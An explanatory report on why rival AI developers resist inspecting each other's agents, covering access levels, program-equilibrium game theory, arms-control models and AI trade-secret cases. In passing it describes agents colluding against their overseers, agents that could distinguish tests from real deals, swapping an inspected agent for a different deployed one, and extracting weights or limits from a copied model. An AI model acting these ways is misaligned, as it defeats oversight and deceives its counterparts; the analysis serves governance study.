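# Commercial and national-security barriers to inspection between rival developers' AI systems

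## What one developer would have to show another

In mutual inspection, two parties who do not fully trust each other let each other examine the AI systems that act for them, or evidence about those systems, to learn what the systems are or how they will act. Nobody can inspect a human negotiator's mind for an intention to cheat, but *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI agents consist of code that other agents could in theory read. However, the owners of capable systems keep secret most of what an inspector would need to see, partly for commercial reasons and partly for reasons of national security.

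A sale in Moscow in November 2026 shows why one developer would want to inspect another's AI system. At a conference hosted by the Russian bank Sber, an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to plan and take actions for someone) acting for the Russian fertiliser company PhosAgro bought 100 tons of reagent from an agent acting for the Indian company Pharcos. Chugueva (2026), in *Experts unlock next AI frontiers, from agentic trade to robot ballet*, reports that the two agents autonomously negotiated and executed the deal, which was worth about $322,600.

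Suppose the two agents run on models from different developers. PhosAgro would like to know whether the seller's agent tells the truth about stock and purity and will keep to the terms it agrees to. With a reliable answer, PhosAgro's own agent could pay earlier, state the quantity it really needs and drop some penalty clauses. Pharcos is in the same position. Without an answer, both agents have reason to hold back.

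An agent's behavior can depend heavily on its underlying model. In the auction experiment in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), one model bid honestly every time, as the auction's rules were meant to encourage, while another from the same family and provider almost never bid its exact true value. The outcomes could still look equally efficient from outside. A company that lets agents negotiate for it is therefore taking a risk on the model behind each one, usually without realizing it.

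More knowledge does not always produce better deals, though. In *When Agents Meet*, Venkit, Wu and colleagues (2026) had agents for the software company Salesforce haggle over ten terms of a car sale. When the researchers told the seller's agent what the buyer cared about most, sellers did worse and the share of failed deals rose from 13% to 22%. The sellers were given a list of priorities and inspected nothing, so this is only indirect evidence about inspection, but it suggests that an agent may not make good use of what it learns.

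### The system, its developer and its principal

Each side of such a deal involves a system, a developer and a principal. The system is the agent itself. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a model, a harness (software that turns the model's outputs into actions and feeds back the results) and a scaffold (the tools, memory and services around it). The developer is the company that trained the model. The principal is the person, company or state the system acts for.

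Sometimes the company that develops an agent is also its principal. In an example from *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip. The agency built its agent and runs it for its own business, and the family cannot see inside it. The agency's agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission.

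More often, a firm rents a model that someone else trained, so full inspection needs the consent of both the firm and the developer. PhosAgro could show a counterpart the instructions it gave its agent, but only the developer could show the weights, and it should not reveal what a customer is willing to pay.

One developer may also supply both sides. Sber makes the language model GigaChat, and two trading firms could each rent an agent that runs on it. Neither firm could then learn how the other's agent differs from its own by inspecting the model, because the difference would lie in what each firm had told its copy. Reid and colleagues expect such overlap to be common, since companies tend to buy from the same few providers. They note that a firm cannot observe the overlap unless an agreement requires its counterpart to disclose it.

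### What there is to inspect, and to steal

Most of what researchers know about the value of each kind of evidence comes from testing AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes what an outside evaluator gains from each kind and what the company risks. Applying this analysis to two negotiating agents takes some inference.

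Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. An inspector who holds them can watch the model's internal activity, search for inputs that make it misbehave, and retrain it slightly to bring out abilities it does not normally display. A rival who copies them can run the model without having paid to train it. Partial access also reveals information about the model. Charnock and colleagues warn that the probabilities a model assigns to its possible next words can be enough to work out its size and parts of its architecture, and that signals from deeper inside the model might let an inspector recover some of the weights.

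An evaluator can use information about training data to guess what a model may have learned. Charnock and colleagues describe a range of disclosure. At the lowest level, a company lists the topics it excluded and the subjects it covered in later training. At an intermediate level, it gives the proportion of the data that has both civilian and harmful uses and estimates how much harmful material got past its filters. At the highest level, it reveals the full composition of the dataset, its contractors, its rules for filtering and removing duplicates, and its methods for generating synthetic data. This would give a competitor enough detail to follow as a recipe. A trading partner would be interested in different details, such as whether the developer trained the model on records of hard bargaining.

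Training methods cover the code, the settings and the design decisions, including what the developer rewarded the model for. PhosAgro might reasonably care whether Pharcos's agent was rewarded for closing deals or for margin. Methods are hard to share just for an inspection, because an inspector who has understood one still knows it afterward. Charnock and colleagues raise this problem even for neutral evaluators, who may unintentionally carry know-how from one AI company to the next when they review several.

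Deployment details cover how a model is run in practice, including its instructions, tools, safeguards, version and costs. They matter because the same model can perform quite differently with different software around it. A rival could copy that software, and an attacker could use the safety filters' thresholds to evade them. Charnock and colleagues rank the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any conversation, among the least sensitive things a company could show an evaluator. In a negotiation, however, the prompt may contain the highest price the buyer will pay, so it is the most useful item for the other side to see and the last one the buyer would share.

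Much of this material is also a trade secret, meaning valuable information that the law protects only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer who lets a rival inspect it without strict conditions may lose both the secret and its legal protection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls the general tension between openness that builds trust and secrecy that keeps information from people who would exploit it the "transparency-security trade-off". The trade-off is sharpest between rivals, because access that proves compliance also reveals information the inspector can exploit.

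### Levels of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues supplied much of the vocabulary for describing how much access an inspector has in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They took the terms black-, grey- and white-box from software security testing and added "de facto white-box" and "outside-the-box". Brundage and colleagues also include access to a company's people and internal records.

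| Level | What the inspector can do | What a rival could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Read safety reports, regulatory filings and research papers | Nothing that is not already public |
| Black-box | Send the model inputs and read its outputs | Answers on which to train a competing model |
| Grey-box | Also see word probabilities and some internal activity | Clues to the model's size and architecture |
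| De facto white-box | Run any analysis through an interface that prevents copying | Internal signals that might allow partial reconstruction |
| White-box | Examine and alter the weights and all internal activity | A working copy of the model |
| Outside-the-box | Read code, training data, internal test results and deployment details | The recipe for building and running the model |
| Staff and records | Interview employees, read board minutes, sit in on meetings | Plans, and know-how that nobody has written down |

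Even black-box access carries some risk, because it allows distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that the new model acquires some of the other's abilities. Researchers disagree about the boundaries between access levels. Charnock and colleagues count retraining a model on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues reserve retraining for the two white-box levels.

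The rows are not cumulative either. Casper and colleagues point out that an auditor with complete white-box access still cannot assess the training data or the source code, since neither is in the weights. Someone who reads all the documentation may never have queried the model. How much access an auditor needs to reach sound conclusions is partly an empirical question, which experiments have begun to address.

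### Why full access still leaves gaps

Suppose a developer grants everything in the table. An inspector would still face two difficulties, and neither comes from secrecy.

The weights of a language model cannot be read as instructions. In an ordinary trading program, a reader can find the line that compares an offer with a limit and see what happens on either side of it. A language model's weights are billions of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs score well, and no particular number corresponds to a rule such as "never promise stock that does not exist". Formal results on the gains from programs that read each other mostly assume that the programs are legible in a way that weights are not.

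An inspector largely has to run a model to find out what it does, and there are too many possible inputs to try them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10^5000 possible messages of 1,000 fragments. Reid and colleagues add that small changes in a prompt's wording can change what a language model does, and that researchers still find this unreliability hard to characterise.

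White-box tools let an inspector search systematically for bad inputs, where a black-box tester has to guess, and look for internal patterns associated with lying or honesty. Charnock and colleagues cite work in which such methods found dangerous behaviour that input-output testing had missed. This evidence about an agent's tendencies can raise or lower PhosAgro's confidence that Pharcos's agent will deal honestly, but it cannot establish what the agent will do when a particular shipment runs late. Hammond and colleagues suggest simulation as another route, because the same software can be run many times on different inputs even when nobody understands how it works inside. However, a useful simulation would need the agent's actual instructions, which its principal wants to hide.

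The other difficulty is that the copy an inspector examines may not be the one later used, sometimes for innocent reasons. Charnock and colleagues observe that a developer may change a model so much in the last weeks before release that the evaluators' version no longer resembles the product. Brundage and colleagues think an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks, and want each finding to state the model version and safety configuration it depends on.

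An agent's circumstances can also change during a deal. Reid and colleagues give the example of a procurement agent with a spending limit of $20,000. Partway through several days of negotiation, its owner notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects the record. The agent, which read its limit only once at the start, closes the deal above $10,000. A seller who had inspected the agent on the first day would have found nothing wrong.

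Hammond and colleagues warn that companies might claim to run one kind of agent while running another. A developer could present an honest agent for inspection and then deploy a different one, perhaps with the same weights and one new sentence in its instructions. Ruling this out requires proof of what is running at the moment of the deal. The usual candidate is attestation, a hardware-signed statement identifying the program that the hardware is running.

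### Three kinds of check

Discussions of AI inspection often fail to distinguish three situations: a regulator checking a developer, one developer checking another, and one AI system checking another during a transaction. These differ in what the inspection is meant to establish, how long it can take and what the inspected side could lose.

A regulator, or an evaluator working to a regulator's standard, asks whether a company's models and practices are safe enough. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, and at least 20 working days for most evaluations. The code does not specify what is appropriate, and Charnock and colleagues propose reading it as a scale from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. These inspectors sell no competing model, so the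 developer mainly has to fear a leak.

When one developer inspects another, it inevitably sees information it could profit from. The inspector is usually checking whether its rival is keeping a promise, such as one to limit some line of development. Brundage and colleagues judge that competing governments are unlikely to give each other enough access for meaningful verification, and they recommend using independent auditors as intermediaries. They still consider direct access to some systems conceivable, since states have inspected each other's missile sites.

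One AI system checking another needs to establish only how this particular copy, with these instructions, will behave in this deal, and it may have seconds to do so. Most audits of developers would help little here, even if the results were public and current, because a finding that a model cannot help build a weapon has no bearing on whether it will misstate a delivery date. Evidence from practice is also scarce. Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that mutual reading of code had yet to find practical applications. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues still wrote that a company cannot examine the design, configuration or current state of a counterpart's agent. They advise against demanding full inspectability and prefer shared monitoring across all the agents in a market.

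Ciliberto and colleagues go further and try to make the question unnecessary. In their travel contract, the agency's agent works inside a sealed program called the Airlock. To take any action, the agent must supply a proof that the action respects the agreed terms, and the Airlock checks that proof. Both sides verify the Airlock by attestation before they sign, and neither examines the agent. The terms cap spending at €2,000 and require any hotel to have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The hotel that pays the commission is rated 5, so no valid proof exists and the booking fails, even though the family never learns about the commission.

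## Formal models of when rivals can afford inspection

Game theorists have studied arrangements in which two agents read each other in full before acting, the opposite of Ciliberto and colleagues' sealed contract. Their models give an upper limit on what two rivals could gain from inspection, while models from economics and arms control show what the rivals could lose.

### What agents could gain by reading each other

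In a single deal, each of two agents can keep its promises (cooperate) or break them (defect). If both cooperate, each earns 3. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. If both defect, each earns 1. In this prisoner's dilemma, each agent earns more by defecting whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both defect and earn 1, although both would prefer 3.

In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each side submits a program instead of choosing an action, and each program can read the other's text. Suppose both sides submit this one: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise, defect." The texts match, so both cooperate and earn 3. If one side switches to any other program, the remaining program defects and the side that switched earns at most 1, so neither side has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs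 a program equilibrium, and the proof works for any payoffs ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma.

Tennenholtz also proved that the same method can sustain any outcome the players could reach by their own choices, provided each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff, which is 1 in this example. One agent could therefore always cooperate while the other cooperates only half the time, earning them averages of 1.5 and 4 respectively, and this would be just as stable as both earning 3. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, because neither side gains by cooperating with a program that always defects. The two sides therefore still have to settle on cooperation, even though reading each other's programs makes it possible.

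Rivals could not use Tennenholtz's program as it stands, because their systems would never be identical. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) calls this equilibrium "highly fragile", since adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect. Even two firms that rent the same model give it different instructions. If rivals agreed to run identical systems, they would have no secrets left to protect from each other.

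Later researchers replaced the comparison of texts with a search for a proof. One such program cooperates only if it can prove, within a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of this program will cooperate with each other if the length limit is long enough. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. If a proof system can show that a proof of some claim would make the claim true, then it can prove the claim. Here the claim is that both programs cooperate. If a proof existed within the limit, each program would find it and cooperate, which would make the claim true. By the theorem, such a proof therefore exists.

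This can work even if the programs share no text, but the outcome depends on what each program does when it can't find a proof. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) paired the cautious program with one that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. They proved that the cautious program defects and the trusting one cooperates, whatever the length limit. With the payoffs above, the trusting side would earn nothing.

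None of this carries over directly to language models. Duclaux and colleagues say the proof search is impractical to run even for their toy programs, and instead work out mathematically what the programs do. A language model's weights are far harder to interpret than those programs.

### How much an agent has to see

Real inspectors would see only part of a rival's system, so Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that have imperfect information about their opponent. These programs receive a probability for each program the opponent might be.

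Suppose each side submits a single program and can always replace it with one that looks the same to the other side but acts differently. Duclaux and colleagues first show that the possible stable outcomes are then exactly those of the original game, however much information the agents receive about each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides defect. To change these outcomes, inspection has to rule out at least some such replacements. They give the example of black-box testing, which can deter cheating only if the agent cannot tell a test from a real deal.

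They then ran simulations with eight short programs. Each program was willing to cooperate with certain opponents, and it cooperated when it was confident enough that it faced one of them. The researchers varied the confidence required and how much information each program had about its opponent. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removed. Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency rose. When programs required 80% confidence, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 full cooperation became stable and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required 50% confidence needed a transparency of only 0.14 if the information concerned behavior and 0.07 if it concerned code, while programs that required certainty needed complete transparency.

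These thresholds come from eight toy programs and one set of payoffs. They also depend on an assumption about an open question in logic. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still supports cooperation, but there is no single threshold. Even so, the simulations suggest that rivals might not need full access to cooperate if they accept some risk. Duclaux and colleagues treat the result as a warning, because their "cooperation" represents AI agents colluding against the people who oversee them.

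### Revealing secrets only to an agent that commits not to exploit them

Tennenholtz's players have no private information beyond their programs, but companies and states have other private information that an inspection can expose. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, illustrate the problem with two countries on the verge of war over territory. Country 1 proposes a division without knowing whether Country 2's army is strong. If Country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely, it offers too little, and Country 2 goes to war if its army is strong.

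Country 2 could avoid the war by admitting inspectors to confirm its strength, but they would also learn which of two sites is its weak point. Country 1 would not risk a sneak attack without knowing this, because it would lose more by guessing wrong than it would gain by guessing right. If it knew, it would be certain to gain by attacking. Country 2 therefore refuses the inspectors and the war goes ahead, even though both countries were able to reveal everything.

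In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each player chooses a commitment device before play. The device determines what its owner will do and to whom it will disclose its owner's private information, and it can depend on the other players' devices. Country 2's device could disclose everything if Country 1's device commits Country 1 to a fair division and no sneak attack, and otherwise disclose nothing and fight. Country 1 then learns where the weak point is only after giving up the ability to exploit it.

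DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem covers any number of players. With such devices, an outcome can be an equilibrium if, first, the players can achieve it by coordinating their actions and, second, each player, knowing its own secrets, expects at least as much as it would get under the worst punishment the others could impose. These outcomes include every efficient one that meets the second condition, where efficient means that no player could do better without another doing worse. Earlier theorems also required that no player could gain by lying about its secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop this requirement because the devices disclose only true information, so players cannot lie.

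That is a strong assumption, and the theorem needs several more. Each device must bind its owner, and the other devices must be able to respond to it correctly. The players must start with the same beliefs about what the others' secrets might be, and must share a trustworthy source of random numbers to coordinate with. They must also be able to withhold their secrets from a player who deviates, since the punishment may depend on that player not knowing them. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither today's institutions nor today's AI systems have such abilities, and they present the theorem as an ideal standard.

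The devices in the theorem recognize only one agreed set of devices, so they are fragile in the same way as Tennenholtz's program. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore wrote a more flexible program that runs the other side's program to see whether it discloses and cooperates. Two such programs could run each other forever, so each has a small probability ε of cooperating without completing the usual checks. A cheat can exploit this to gain at most u[1/(1 − ε)² − 1], where u is the largest payoff in the game. With a largest payoff of 5 and an ε of 1%, that is about 0.10. The programs rely on a shared source of randomness, and *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* proves that without one, programs that only run each other cannot reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's can.

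An agent that reveals its source code so that the other side can read its commitments may also reveal its secrets. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects to conditional commitments partly because they require agents to reveal their strategies or code. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy code separate from the code that holds private information. Alternatively, each agent could put a copy of itself in the same sealed box. The copies would read each other completely but could report only what they had agreed to do and disclose, and the box would delete its contents if a copy tried to pass on anything else.

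### What the inspected side can lose

A purchase shows the danger of inspection on a smaller scale. Suppose a company tells its agent to pay up to 100 for a part that costs the seller 60 to supply. If the two sides settle on 80, each gains 20. But if the seller's agent can read the buyer's instructions, it asks for 99, and the buyer's agent accepts because the price is within its limit. The seller then gains 39 and the buyer gains 1.

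Secrecy can hurt both sides in this example too. A seller who wrongly believes that the buyer can pay 130 might ask for 120 and lose the sale, and each side would then miss a gain of 20. Inspection would save the sale, but the buyer would get only 1 of the 40 it created. The buyer therefore has little reason to agree to inspection, and good reason to refuse if it expects to settle near 80 anyway. A device like DiGiovanni and Clifton's would solve this by revealing the buyer's limit only to a seller's agent that had committed to a price midway between the seller's cost and that limit. The seller would have to reveal its cost of 60 on the same terms.

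*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) summarizes research in which agents give up some of their payoff to simulate each other before they act. Simulation can produce cooperation when distrust is the only obstacle, but it can also leave the players worse off by making new threats possible. An agent can test threats on a simulated copy of its opponent and find out which ones the opponent gives in to, without reading the opponent's limit directly.

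In the purchase, the seller's agent could have checked whether the buyer pays its bills without seeing the limit. But sometimes the other side needs to evaluate the secret itself. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem, now known as the disclosure paradox, in which a buyer cannot judge a secret without seeing it and need not pay once it has. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple model of the problem. A seller has an invention worth ω, a number between 0 and 1 that only the seller knows. Working alone, the seller can realize a fraction α of that value. The seller discloses a part worth d, and the buyer then either pays a price P or takes what it has seen without paying.

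| | Seller receives | Buyer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays | P + α(ω − d) | d − P |
| Buyer takes it without paying | α(ω − d) | d |

The buyer gets d by using the disclosed information without paying and d − P by paying, so the buyer never pays a price above zero. Since disclosure would lose the seller αd, the seller discloses nothing. If the invention is worth 0.8 and the seller can realize half of that alone, the seller gets 0.4 and the other 0.4 is never realized. Disclosing half the invention would reduce the seller's payoff to 0.2.

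The baseline model does not include courts. Stephenson and colleagues argue that confidentiality agreements and patents often fail to protect knowledge, because the owner has to notice the misuse, prove it and show harm, and its use leaves little evidence. They cite a study of 1,600 start-ups seeking funding, which found that many partnerships never form because the entrepreneur fears imitation. They propose letting two AI agents negotiate inside sealed hardware.

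The paradox applies fully when one developer wants to judge another's training method. It applies less when the inspector only wants to know whether an agent will keep its commitments, because the inspection then reveals the valuable secret only incidentally, and someone may be able to filter it out.

### Coe and Vaynman's floor and ceiling

Arms control treaties pose this second kind of problem, since an inspector counting missiles may also learn how to destroy them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states arm at great expense when both sides would be better off agreeing not to. They argue that the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete because a state could always prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect.

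Their model has two states, A and B, that dispute something divisible, such as territory. B may arm, and A may monitor B. In each round:

1. A either offers B a share of what they dispute or takes a costly action that ends the game, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own.
2. B opens itself to monitoring or stays closed, and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict.
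3. If B accepts, it decides whether to invest in arms. This costs k and succeeds with probability λ. A learns of a success at once.
4. If B invested and failed, A detects the attempt with probability t. There are no false alarms.

Once B has new arms, A must offer it more to avoid a conflict, which is why B is tempted to invest.

Opening up raises t and may also improve A's prospects in a conflict while worsening B's, because inspectors see more than they came to check. Without a deal, B stays closed and invests, and A may respond with force or with arms of its own (Proposition 1). Coe and Vaynman note in their online appendix that B stays closed to keep A from exploiting what it would see, not to hide its arming, which A fully expects. A state may therefore refuse inspectors even if it has no violation to conceal.

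A deal requires B not to arm, and A to make more generous offers in return. Proposition 2 covers deals in which B stays closed and A relies on spies and satellites. In slightly simplified notation, such a deal is possible if and only if

δ[λ + t(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. G is how much better off B would be with new arms than under the punishment for cheating, and δ is the weight each side gives to the next round compared with this one. The left-hand side is what deters B. S is the value the deal saves compared with the punishment, and the most A can offer as a reward. B loses that reward if its investment succeeds, which A sees immediately, or if the investment fails and A detects it. The smallest t that satisfies the inequality is the floor, below which A cannot trust B to comply.

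If A's own intelligence falls short of the floor, B can open up. Proposition 3 gives two conditions for an open deal. One is the same inequality with the higher t, adjusted because A may now be able to punish B while B is exposed. The other is

1 + δW + R ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

W is what A would get from a conflict while B is open. R is what B could expect from expelling the inspectors and then arming. The right-hand side is the total to be divided over all present and future rounds, at 1 per round. If the two sides' alternatives add up to more than this total, no division can keep both of them in the deal. W rises as B opens up further, so openness has a ceiling, which is the highest level at which A would still rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned.

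When one side's own intelligence-gathering is not enough, a deal is possible only if the least monitoring needed to deter cheating is no more than the most the inspected side can accept. Coe and Vaynman use this condition to explain disputes from the Cold War to Iraq's weapons inspections. More monitoring is needed when the banned item is small, quick to make or easy to confuse with something legal. The inspected side can accept less when its other secrets lie close to what the inspectors must examine. Coe and Vaynman also prove that, in their model, a deal is always possible if monitoring leaks nothing useful, however tempting it is to cheat, and that the monitoring never has to be perfect.

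### A toy example

A much simpler calculation, with invented numbers that do not come from Coe and Vaynman, shows how the floor and ceiling interact. Suppose a company gains 10 if it cheats undetected and loses 30 if the inspector catches it, which happens with probability t. The company expects no net gain from cheating if 10(1 − t) is no more than 30t, so the floor for t is 0.25.

The inspector also learns other things during an inspection. It gains e × t if it exploits them, where e measures how much useful information leaks for a given chance of detection. But exploiting them ends the deal, and the inspector then loses 6. It keeps the deal if e × t is no more than 6, so the ceiling on t is 6/e.

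| Leak (e) | Floor | Ceiling | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | No |
| 20 (the second case with a filter) | 0.25 | 0.30 | Yes |

A filter that halves the leak without reducing detection restores the deal in the last row. With these numbers, a deal is possible for any e up to 24. The parties could also lower the floor by raising the penalty for cheating. If the penalty rose from 30 to 57, a detection probability of 0.15 would be enough, and a deal would be possible even with e at 40.

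In mutual inspection each side inspects the other, so inspection has to work in both directions. Coe and Vaynman's appendix extends their model to two states that can both arm, and the main results hold. But rivals are rarely equal, and a company that is behind learns more from inspecting the leader than the leader learns from inspecting it. If inspection leaked 40 from the leader and 12 from its rival, the rival would be willing but the leader would refuse.

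False alarms also narrow the range in which a deal is possible. Coe and Vaynman exclude them, but a test for dishonesty in a language model would produce some. If the inspector wrongly accuses an honest company 10% of the time, and the company then loses the same 30, honesty becomes less attractive and the floor rises to 0.325. The filter that lowered e to 20 would no longer be enough to make a deal possible.

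### How well the arms model fits AI

The model needs the least adjustment when the parties are states. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that military AI is probably harder to verify than biological weapons, because software is intangible, changes quickly and is hard to distinguish from its civilian versions. These properties raise the floor. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) describes leaks that would lower the ceiling. Inspectors who enter a data center to confirm its computing power might also see what kind of security system protects it. Some methods of verifying an AI model could reveal properties unknown even to its developers, which could help a rival catch up.

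In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) agree that these problems probably rule out arms control for AI in general, but make an exception for projects to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything). They expect such projects to need enormous data centers that rivals can already see from outside. States could also keep those data centers separate from the ones that run their military systems, so inspectors would have less to discover by accident.

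They also dispute that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If racing risks war or loss of control over the AI, each state prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained too. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone is worth 2, a race between both is worth 1, and restraint while the other races is worth 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is at least a one in nine chance that the other will. Even poor verification could provide that much confidence. The argument depends on both governments believing that the race is this dangerous. It doesn't apply to an ordinary purchase, where a seller who has read the buyer's price limit always gains by using it.

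Companies fit Coe and Vaynman's model less well, because a rival can copy their product. In the model, B is exposed only while it is open. If A starts making stingy offers, B can close again, and A loses the advantage that inspection gave it. This prospect helps deter A from making such offers. A developer whose rival has copied its weights cannot respond this way, because the copy still works after the inspectors leave. The developer recovers its advantage only when the copied AI system becomes obsolete.

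Exploitation is also easy to notice in the arms model, because it means a war or an arms race, which hurts A too and ends the deal. A company that picks up a useful training technique during an inspection can instead apply it quietly, save money and keep the deal going. In the toy example, if the other side has only a one in five chance of noticing, the inspector's expected loss falls from 6 to 1.2. Even the mild leak of 12 then has a ceiling of 0.10, well below the floor. Companies can take each other to court, which states mostly cannot do, but a court can punish only the copying that somebody discovers and proves.

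Copying makes the leak worse when the inspected party is an AI agent. A seller with a working copy of the buyer's agent can test offers on it, resetting it after each one. If the buyer's price limit is a whole number from 1 to 100, the seller can find it within seven tries by repeatedly halving the range, without reading the agent's instructions. The buyer can make the copy useless for finding the limit by changing the limit before the real negotiation. But if the buyer can change the agent after the inspection, the seller can no longer rely on anything else the inspection established.

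When the inspector is an AI agent, its owner can agree to have it erased after it reports whether the other agent will keep its word. Human inspectors remember what they saw, and this is a large part of what e measures. An AI inspector could read everything but leave behind only its report, so detection could stay high while the leak became very small, much as in DiGiovanni and Clifton's sealed box. Both sides would need proof of the erasure, and they would also have to restrict the report. If the inspector could answer any seven yes-or-no questions its owner chose, it could reveal the buyer's limit exactly, so the parties would have to agree on the questions before the inspection.

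## Court cases, theft and copying among AI companies

Coe and Vaynman treat what an inspection leaks as a single quantity. Lawsuits, prosecutions and public accusations from 2024 to 2026 show in more detail what AI companies have lost, or say they have lost. Most of these cases involve employees who changed jobs, or rivals who queried a model that was already on sale. None arose from an agreed inspection, so they are only indirect evidence about inspection, but they suggest how much a developer could recover if an inspector misused what it saw.

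### What trade secret law protects

Under US federal law, information is a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because competitors do not know it and could not easily find it out by proper means. Weights, training code and training methods can all qualify. The owner can sue anyone who obtains the secret by theft, deception or breach of a duty of confidence, or who knowingly uses a secret that someone else obtained that way.

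A company has no trade secret claim against a rival that develops the same training method independently or works it out by studying a lawfully acquired product. To win in court, the company must therefore show how the rival got the information, which is often the hardest part to prove.

The condition about reasonable steps matters most for inspection. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the US Supreme Court said that an owner who discloses a secret to people with no duty to keep it confidential loses the property right in it. If a developer explains its training method to a rival's engineers without a confidentiality agreement, the rival can use the method, and the developer will struggle to stop anyone else who learns it from them.

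A written agreement that identifies the information, limits its use and restricts who may see it would normally preserve trade-secret protection. If an inspector breaches the agreement by publishing the method, the developer can sue the inspector but cannot make the method secret again once other companies have read it.

An AI agent could disclose confidential information in seconds. If PhosAgro's agent shows its instructions to Pharcos's agent before the two firms have agreed on confidentiality, PhosAgro may lose legal protection for whatever the instructions contain. That loss hardly matters for a price limit, which is no longer useful once the deal closes, but it matters more for instructions that a firm spent months refining and uses in every negotiation.

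### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, took the company's secrets while he had authorized access to them. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* (2026) cites trial evidence that he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's custom AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer.

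During those months Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began founding another. He told potential investors that he could adapt Google's designs to build a supercomputer for AI. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. In August, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that Judge Vince Chhabria had thrown out the espionage convictions for lack of such proof and upheld the theft convictions. He found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft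 Trial*.

Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison. Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution. He is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

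An inspector checking how an agent behaves would not need most of what Ding took. Chip designs contain no information about whether a model lies, so a developer could withhold them without making the inspection less useful. But a rival checking a promise to limit computing power would need to examine some of the same hardware and software.

### xAI against a former engineer and OpenAI

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, brought two suits over one engineer, Xuechen Li. xAI's *Complaint* (2025), filed that August, accuses Li of misappropriating trade secrets, breaching a confidentiality agreement, unlawfully accessing data and committing fraud. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that xAI alleges Li admitted stealing secrets about Grok to take to OpenAI. Li has denied wrongdoing, and the suit against him was still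 pending in June 2026.

xAI then sued OpenAI in September 2025, at first accusing it of poaching staff and encouraging them to bring confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that version in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it. In her order, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she wrote that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but to no misconduct by OpenAI itself.

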